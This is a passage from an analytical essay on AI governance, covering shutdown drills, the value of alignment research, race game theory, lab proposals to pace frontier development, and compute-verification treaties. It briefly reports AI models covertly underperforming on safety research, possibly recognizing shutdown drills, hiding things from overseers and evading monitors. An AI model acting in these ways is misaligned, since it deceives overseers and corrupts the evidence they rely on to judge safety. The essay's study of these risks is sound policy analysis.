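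Regulators could also require companies to show that they can shut their models down. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to an earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could do this in an emergency, but the final law's transparency section doesn't include that duty. None of the theorems rules out such a requirement, and regulators could go further by requiring regular drills. About 3,000 successful drills in a row would show that shutdown fails less than once in a thousand attempts, provided that the model behaves the same way in a real emergency. A model that recognized the drills might not, but the drills would still expose companies that couldn't shut down even a model that didn't resist.

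## Whether to fund alignment research that may never succeed

Safety cases, agreement among scientists and shutdown drills depend on research, much of it on alignment. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever build a controlled or aligned superintelligence, the most ambitious part of this research cannot succeed, and funders may reasonably ask why they should pay for it.

### Asking for a proof first

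Yampolskiy thinks people should show that the control problem is solvable before they try to build controlled AI, so as not to waste "precious resources". He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says it is solvable, and would ideally like a constructive proof, meaning one that shows how to do it. An opinion piece in The Hill repeats the argument almost word for word but sets a much easier standard for control, "a sufficient level of accuracy" instead of "one hundred percent accuracy".

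A funder who requires proof that alignment is solvable before supporting research on it would never fund the work that might produce that proof. A constructive proof would be a solution, or most of one. Even a proof that only showed a solution exists would be a major result in alignment research, and the work to produce it would also need funding.

It makes more sense to demand proof that a superintelligence can be controlled from the companies that want to build one than from alignment researchers. If the companies wrongly assume that someone will be able to control it, everyone bears the risk, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only its grant. Yampolskiy ends his paper by asking for more funding for safety research, which fits this view.

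Funders and researchers in other fields rarely wait for proof that a problem can be solved. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without knowing whether anyone can prove it. The essay *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* compares safe AI with the flying machine and the perpetual motion machine, which both seemed impossible, though only the second was.

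People also give up on problems that nobody has proved impossible. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle, although nobody proved that squaring the circle was impossible until 1882. The Academy based its decision on repeated failures, and it was right. A long record of failure can therefore be a good reason to stop funding research, but alignment research is only about 25 years old, and for most of that time very few people worked on it.

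### Whether safety research makes things worse

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thinks that the research does more harm than waste money. His essay, Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, relies on Yampolskiy's paper and argues roughly as follows:

1. Any method of controlling a superintelligence will be only probabilistic, not airtight.
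2. AI that reaches human level may become superintelligent almost overnight, and will then exploit any hole in its controls, however small.
3. Imperfect methods will therefore fail.
4. In the meantime, they encourage companies to keep building more powerful AI, in the belief that someone will find a solution in time.

Hunt applies this to executive orders and industry standards as well as research, and concludes that the world should pause development of leading models while it debates what to do.

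The third step doesn't follow, because a method can be probabilistic in two ways. A fence with a small hole will hold most animals, but an animal that tests every plank will get out. The farmer may instead be unsure whether the fence has a hole. If there is a 90% chance that it has none, even the cleverest animal has a 90% chance of staying inside.

Hunt raised his worry with Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI. Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that methods are either "good enough" or "not good enough", depending on how the technology develops. When Hunt asked what would happen if AI improved explosively before anyone had strong solutions, Leike told him he already knew the answer.

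Leike's standard is sensible, but it protects people only if a company stops when its methods are not good enough. He resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that the company had put new products ahead of safety.

Yampolskiy agreed with Hunt that solutions can only be probabilistic, but thought they might still be better than nothing. He said research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to maybe 2%. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely, and Yampolskiy replied that this still meant there was a chance.

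Even 1% is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's claim that no safe design exists, unless he is allowing that his argument may be wrong. Anyone unsure about the argument should do the same. Someone who is 90% confident that alignment is impossible, and gives researchers a 20% chance of solving it in time if it is possible, should put the overall chance of success at 2%.

### Weighing the gain against the side effects

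Hunt and Yampolskiy are disagreeing about two quantities. Let q be the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and s the chance that it is safe if they do. If an unsafe superintelligence means disaster, the chance of disaster is

q(1 − s).

Suppose that q is 50% and that the research does not affect it. With Yampolskiy's figures, the chance of disaster is then 49.5% without the research and 49% with it. With eight billion people alive, that reduction of half a percentage point would save 40 million lives on average, which would justify spending far more on alignment than anyone does now.

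But if the research also makes companies or governments slightly more willing to build a superintelligence, and q rises to about 50.5%, the whole gain disappears. More generally, if research raises the chance of safety from s to s′, the gain disappears when q rises by

q(s′ − s) / (1 − s′).

The table shows what this means when q starts at 50%.

| Chance of safety without research | Chance of safety with research | Chance of disaster without research | Chance of disaster with research, if q stays at 50% | Value of q that cancels the gain |
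|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 49.5% | 49% | 50.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 49.5% | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 60% | 25% | 20% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 12.5% | 100% |

On Hunt's figures, a rise in q of half a trillionth would be enough to make the research harmful on balance, so almost any encouragement to developers would do so. Someone who expects research to make a superintelligence much safer has far less reason to worry about such side effects.

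Because Yampolskiy expects such a small gain, he can consistently ask for more funding only if he thinks the research hardly affects whether people build superintelligence. He could be right, for instance if companies are determined to build it anyway. If q is already above 99%, raising it to 100% would not cancel even an improvement from 1% to 2%. Hunt has to assume that people might still hold back, and he presumably does, since he calls for a pause.

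Nobody can estimate q to within half a percentage point, so if Yampolskiy's figures are roughly right, we can't tell whether alignment research as a whole does more good than harm. We can still say something about particular kinds of research, because they affect q differently.

The formula also leaves out time and the benefits of a safe superintelligence. During a halt, researchers could keep raising s while nobody built a superintelligence, so a halt would make the research more valuable. A funder who counted the benefits of a safe superintelligence would tolerate a somewhat larger rise in q.

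### Which research encourages developers

Safety research can make AI more attractive to build. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, which later helped make ChatGPT a popular product. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges a debate over whether this work was "really" safety research, since it also makes money, and argues that it was. The technique probably made models safer and also gave companies a reason to build bigger ones.

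Anthropic calls this kind of work alignment capabilities and distinguishes it from alignment science, which tests whether the methods work and tries to expose their limits. Hunt's objection applies much better to alignment capabilities than to alignment science. A study showing that a safety method fails gives companies less reason for confidence, and Hunt would need such studies to persuade governments to pause.

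The side effects may be largest when the researchers build the most advanced systems themselves. Anthropic argues that it must build them because some dangers may appear only in models near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It accepts that this is a difficult trade-off, since safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. If Anthropic's models lead rivals to move faster, its research would have to make superintelligence considerably safer to compensate.

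### What MIRI and Anthropic planned for failure

MIRI has more than once changed what it funds. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a new research push that relied more on engineering. In 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that the push had "largely failed".

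In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main priorities, ahead of research. It did so because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected (MIRI, 2024). It still thought policy "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work. MIRI had not concluded that alignment was impossible. It kept some technical research going, and it wanted a halt to frontier AI development partly to give researchers more time.

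Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's main strength in the longer run, and she wanted MIRI to do more experiments and help develop safety standards. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation. The state laws that followed mostly require disclosure, so she was right not to count on a halt in that time.

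A commenter on the announcement objected that MIRI was giving up on research too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and said many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared this to physics, where researchers spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. The commenter wanted funders to support more people with unusual ideas of their own.

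This is a good argument against treating the lack of progress as evidence that alignment is impossible. The French Academy had seen far more failures when it gave up on perpetual motion. But the argument doesn't show that anyone will solve alignment before companies build a superintelligence, and MIRI doubted that anyone would.

The change has affected what donations fund. According to MIRI (2025), they used to fund papers on alignment, but more recently they have funded work on technical governance and a book for the public. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes a continuing campaign for a global halt and six new papers from its governance team.

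Anthropic, by contrast, planned to work on alignment without deciding how hard it is. Its 2023 plan describes three possibilities. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

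If safety techniques cannot prevent an AI catastrophe, Anthropic says it will gather as much evidence of this as possible and then "sound the alarm" so that institutions can stop the development of dangerous AI. If the situation is nearly that bad, it might instead support more safety research and a halt to development in the meantime. Safety research is useful in every case, because researchers who try to make AI safe and measure the results will also learn whether they are failing.

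Funders can learn something valuable from alignment research even if no method ever works, and what they learn could lower q. This is a better reason to fund the research than the hope of success alone.

The difficulty is recognizing failure in time. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot. It concludes that it should act as if it might be in that case unless it has enough evidence otherwise. A company that earns money from its models will be tempted to interpret unclear evidence favorably, so it would help if the company published beforehand which results would lead it to stop and let outsiders judge whether they had occurred.

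Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that three Anthropic researchers issued public warnings on their own in September. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct.

In June, Anthropic wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of leading models so that alignment research can keep up. This is close to what Anthropic had planned to do if alignment proved nearly unsolvable. But it called only for the option to pause, and it has continued to release stronger models.

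### Public money for alignment

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. In the first round, AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It offers up to £1 million per project and awarded about £27 million in the first round, an average of about £450,000 per project. The first-round total is less than half the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program.

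A government press release from February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists the other funders, including Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. It also says that progress on alignment will "boost confidence and trust in AI" and so support its adoption. Hunt could cite this as evidence that funders expect alignment research to encourage the use of AI. However, the press release refers to uses such as faster medical scans, and hospitals adopting AI for that purpose does not make superintelligence much more likely.

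The fund does not require applicants to show that alignment is solvable, and it invites them to look for limits. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks for both guarantees and impossibility results on methods for people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, it asks what AI systems can hide from their overseers and what monitors can detect.

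Results like these can save money without showing that control is impossible. For example, a funder who knows Ball and colleagues' theorem can spend less on low-compute external filters meant to guarantee safety and more on ways to inspect the models. Yampolskiy wanted researchers to check for impossibility before they started work, but they can also check one method at a time as they work.

### Paying for a proof of impossibility

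Others want to find out whether alignment research can succeed at all. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* advertises a project to express mathematically one argument that general AI can't be controlled, so that others can easily check it. If the argument holds, the project's organizers want the AI safety community to stop trying to make general AI safe and work on restricting it instead.

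*If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, an online essay, proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The essay argues that if the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated that the first atomic explosion would burn up the atmosphere, governments could have locked up the world's uranium and watched for anyone trying to enrich it. By the same argument, a clear proof about AI would strengthen the case for regulating companies and restraining states.

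Apart from administration, the prize would cost nothing unless someone won it. If q is 50% and s is 1%, a proof that lowered q by one percentage point would reduce the chance of disaster by about one point, twice as much as raising s to 2%. Readers of the essay suggested that the prize should also reward a proof that alignment is possible. The essay's author agreed but noted that such a proof could create a false sense of security.

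Whether a proof would influence governments is much less certain. One reader imagined a chief executive telling a senator that the proof's assumptions did not apply to the company's product. This would often be a fair reply, because a theorem like Turing's would leave open whether a given AI was safe, whereas the calculation about the atmosphere concerned a particular kind of bomb. Another reader pointed out that an effective theorem would have to show that nobody can prove *any* suitable system safe, and that even this would not stop a developer who was 99.9% sure of success without a proof.

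Governments would therefore already have to believe that nobody should build a superintelligence without a mathematical guarantee. The same reader observed that anyone who had convinced them of this would have mostly won the political argument, even without a proof of impossibility.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same theorem. A reader gave the example of the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, who proved that supply can equal demand in every market at once under certain conditions. Some people took this as support for free markets, while others took it as an argument against them because the conditions are unrealistic.

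Governments have had a decade to respond to Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, and none of the main AI laws relies on it. A much stronger theorem might have more influence, as Paul Christiano expected, but funders should probably value impossibility research mainly for what researchers can learn from it.

### Recent evidence on whether alignment is tractable

In a recent study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents looked for ways to reduce alignment failures, and the best methods they found beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If AI can do this work cheaply, even research with a small chance of success may be worth trying.

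But each of those failures came with a way to measure it, so the agents could try many fixes and keep the best. Researchers who want to align a superintelligence also have to decide which problems matter, often without a score to check their choices against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of judgment by asking a model to choose the better of two proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, a result that random guessing would match or beat about one time in 25. The estimated figure for people was 77%.

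The experts could be wrong about which proposals are better, since nobody yet knows what will work. But there is little evidence so far that AI can choose a research program as well as it can carry one out, so funders who want original approaches will have to keep paying people to find them.

Relying on AI agents to do alignment research could also make it harder to tell whether alignment is possible. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) found that one of OpenAI's models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Under Anthropic's plan, repeated failure to make AI safe would be a key sign that the problem is unsolvable. But if AI agents do most of the research, repeated failure could also mean that the agents aren't really trying, so funders would need people to check the work before concluding that alignment is impossible.

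## Whether restraint is more achievable than control

A proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would support a halt only if the companies and countries able to build one could hold back, and keep holding back even when they suspected that others would not. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders gave doubts about such restraint as one of two reasons for building the technology despite its risks. They argued that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

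### A race between two rivals

A simple model shows how beliefs about control affect a race. Two rivals each choose either to race to build a superintelligence or to hold back. If one of them builds a superintelligence and control works, the winner gains 10 and the loser gets nothing. If control fails, both lose 100. If both hold back, each gets 3 from the safer AI they keep using. Let c be the probability that control works.

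A rival who races alone expects

10c − 100(1 − c) = 110c − 100.

This is more than 3 only if c is above 103/110, or about 94%. Below that, neither rival wants to break a mutual halt, because the prize isn't worth the risk even if the other has stopped.

If both race, each has an even chance of winning and expects 105c − 100. A rival who holds back while the other races expects only 100c − 100, since it shares the risk of disaster and cannot win. Each side therefore does better to race if the other is racing. Below 94%, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, although restraint is much better for both sides. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would stop if it were sure enough that the other would too.

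| Chance that control works | Racing alone | Both racing | Holding back while the rival races | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.9 | 3.95 | −1 | No amount is enough |
| 95% | 4.5 | −0.25 | −5 | No amount is enough |
| 90% | −1 | −5.5 | −10 | 53% |
| 50% | −45 | −47.5 | −50 | 5% |
| 10% | −89 | −89.5 | −90 | 0.5% |

The last column shows how much trust a halt requires. If control has a 50% chance of working, holding back is better than racing by 48 if the rival also holds back, and worse by 2.5 if it doesn't. A 5% chance that the rival will hold back is then enough to make holding back the better choice. So the less confident rivals are that control will work, the less they need to trust each other. This supports Paul Christiano's expectation that finding control to be impossible would help countries agree.

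Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a mutual halt. In this model, both conditions hold only if c is between about 94% and 98%. Above 98%, both sides prefer racing to a mutual halt. The difference matters because promises in a prisoner's dilemma do little unless breaking them is penalized, whereas rivals in an assurance game mostly need good information about each other.

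The model assumes that the rivals are equally fast, choose once without seeing each other's choice, and would suffer equally from a disaster. It also assumes that a second racer doesn't make control less likely to work, but competition may lead both to take less care. If control works 50% of the time when one side races but 45% when both do, joining the race yields −52.75 and staying out yields −50, so holding back is better even if the rival races.

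Fear of losing, by contrast, raises the confidence a government needs in its rival's restraint. A government might consider a rival's obedient superintelligence nearly as bad as extinction and value it at −90 instead of zero. With c at 50%, that government would need 34% confidence instead of 5%.

Disagreement about c is a bigger problem. Suppose one rival thinks control has a 97% chance of working and the other thinks 50%. The optimist races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist knows this and races too, although it expects to lose 47.5. With ten developers, one with an estimate above 94% is enough to start the race. An impossibility theorem would therefore have to convince the most confident developer, who is probably the least inclined to think it applies.

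Penalties can deter developers from racing even when arguments don't persuade them to stop. If a developer is certain it can control the AI, and expects to gain 10 by winning and 3 from a mutual halt, a penalty of more than 7 would make racing alone worse for it than the halt. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 14.

### What the AI companies have offered

In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signers a day later (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow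 down yet. This request is sensible in an assurance game, where a company may be willing to stop, but only if others do too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower improvement in AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, and slow the leading developers more generally. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

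Amodei suggests legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's 14-day waits are far too short. He compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that AI needs six more generations to reach a decisive level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days at most, while the waits proposed for the law would add 12 to 18 months. Even these figures overstate the delay, because older models could continue the research during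 the waits. Still, a company that accepts a delay before the law requires it gives its rivals some evidence that it would keep to an agreement, and that evidence is stronger when the company gives up more by waiting.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, a large change from the company's position in 2023. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and that this hurt its competitive position. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI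 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal cannot bind a rival who is confident of keeping control of its AI.

### Choosing a yardstick

For measuring progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had recommended a week earlier. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. To test it, developers use a text it has not seen and record the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

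loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e^loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in a limit on loss. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general ability. A limit on loss could even stop the weaker of two models while allowing the stronger. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on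 Kaplan's article, notes that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

Kaplan's other objections are that developers could easily worsen a model's loss without making it less capable, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries greater risks of misalignment. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

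The AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates how to game the measure with a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would easily notice this, but they might miss subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, in which companies would keep finding better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use, and progress could leap ahead if someone lifted or broke the limit. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because it would gain time and others could improve the standard.

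It is uncertain how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If this also holds for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, giving researchers six years for work they would otherwise have to finish in three.

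### Whether the companies want rules for their own benefit

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules to serve their own interests. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but shares some of this suspicion and does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

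The charge fits some proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost small companies a larger share of their revenue, so they could protect the leaders from competition. But a shared limit on AI capabilities would restrict the most advanced company first and give the others time to catch up. A company can sincerely fear a disaster and still profit from the rules it proposes, so its motives do not show whether the rules are good. Governments can reduce the risk that rules favor the leading companies by letting outsiders write the standards and choose the auditors.

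Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks argued in September that the companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down. He has a point. In the model, a company that gives control only a 10% chance of working gains just 0.5 by joining a race already under way, so people may reasonably ask why it continues. But a company that stops alone leaves the race going. American antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so companies that want to stop together may well need the government's permission.

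The government has so far preferred voluntary measures. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could make the companies somewhat more predictable to one another, but it gives a confident company no reason to stop.

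### Whether governments could agree

A lasting halt would need both the United States and China. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The United States has also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

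Al Jazeera reported that in the same month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

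These statements are weak evidence that anyone would hold back, since they are easy to make and a government could encourage its rivals to slow down while racing ahead itself. They matter more if both governments think control is unlikely to work, because each then needs only a little confidence that the other will hold back. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that at least some influential people in China take the danger seriously. The US government's preference for pressing ahead gives China less reason for confidence.

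### What inspectors could check

Scher and colleagues assume that the parties to their draft treaty would not trust each other, so the treaty relies on verification. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, check how their owners used them, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

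The undecidability theorems are a smaller obstacle to this kind of treaty than to certifying AI. Inspectors can count chips or measure a building's electricity use without predicting what a program will do. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, but a treaty can require developers to use only methods that inspectors know how to check.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would not need to examine every chip. If a secret run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

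1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

This works only for chips that inspectors know about and whose records nobody can falsify, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory.

The concentration of computing power makes restraint easier to achieve. Very few companies can manufacture advanced AI chips, and the largest data centers use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site in Horinger, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. An agreement could therefore start with fairly few sites and suppliers, although China might refuse terms that made its disadvantage permanent.

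Better training methods weaken limits on computing power. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The American state laws apply only above that figure. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 is a hundred times lower, but if methods kept improving, developers could before long do with 10^24 operations what now takes 10^26. The table shows how long that would take.

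| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given ability | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), for pretraining | 3 times | About 4 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | About 2.6 years |
| MIRI, for catching up with earlier models | 16 to 60 times | 13 to 20 months |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives its estimate by putting many tests on a single scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also counts improvements after pretraining, which helps explain its much higher figure. On any of these estimates, a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or also slow research on training methods.

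Limits on computing power may by themselves slow that research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan writes that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which better methods depend on spending on computing, and the length of the tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth in computing power. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which many supporters of a slowdown fear.

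Open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall, are another difficulty for restraint. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best of them, a Chinese model called Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If only the leading American companies stopped, others might pass them within a year. The followers may advance more slowly on their own than these gaps suggest, because some of them train on the leaders' outputs, but a lasting halt would still have to cover them.

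### If people can achieve neither

A halt would be easier to check than a superintelligence's intentions, at least while training the most advanced models takes large numbers of scarce chips. A failure of restraint is also easier to recover from than a failure of control over a superintelligence, which people may have no chance to repair. If a company secretly exceeds a limit and inspectors notice in time, they can shut down its data center and governments can strengthen the treaty. Even a halt that collapses after ten years would give researchers that time to work on control.

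A permanent ban would have to last much longer, and Yampolskiy's thesis that every security system eventually fails also applies to treaties. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years, so it may only postpone the disaster.

People may be unable to achieve either reliable control or a lasting halt. Some who expect both to fail welcome machines as successors, but partial measures could still greatly reduce the chance of disaster. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and a 20% chance that it is safe if they do. The chance of disaster is then 72%. If an imperfect agreement lowers the chance that it is built to 80%, and research raises the chance that it is safe to 30%, the chance of disaster falls to 56%.

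In 2023, OpenAI's leaders concluded that they had to get superintelligence right because it would be difficult to stop people from building it. But that difficulty does not make superintelligence any easier to control. If control is impossible, the only way to reduce the danger is to make superintelligence less likely or to delay it.
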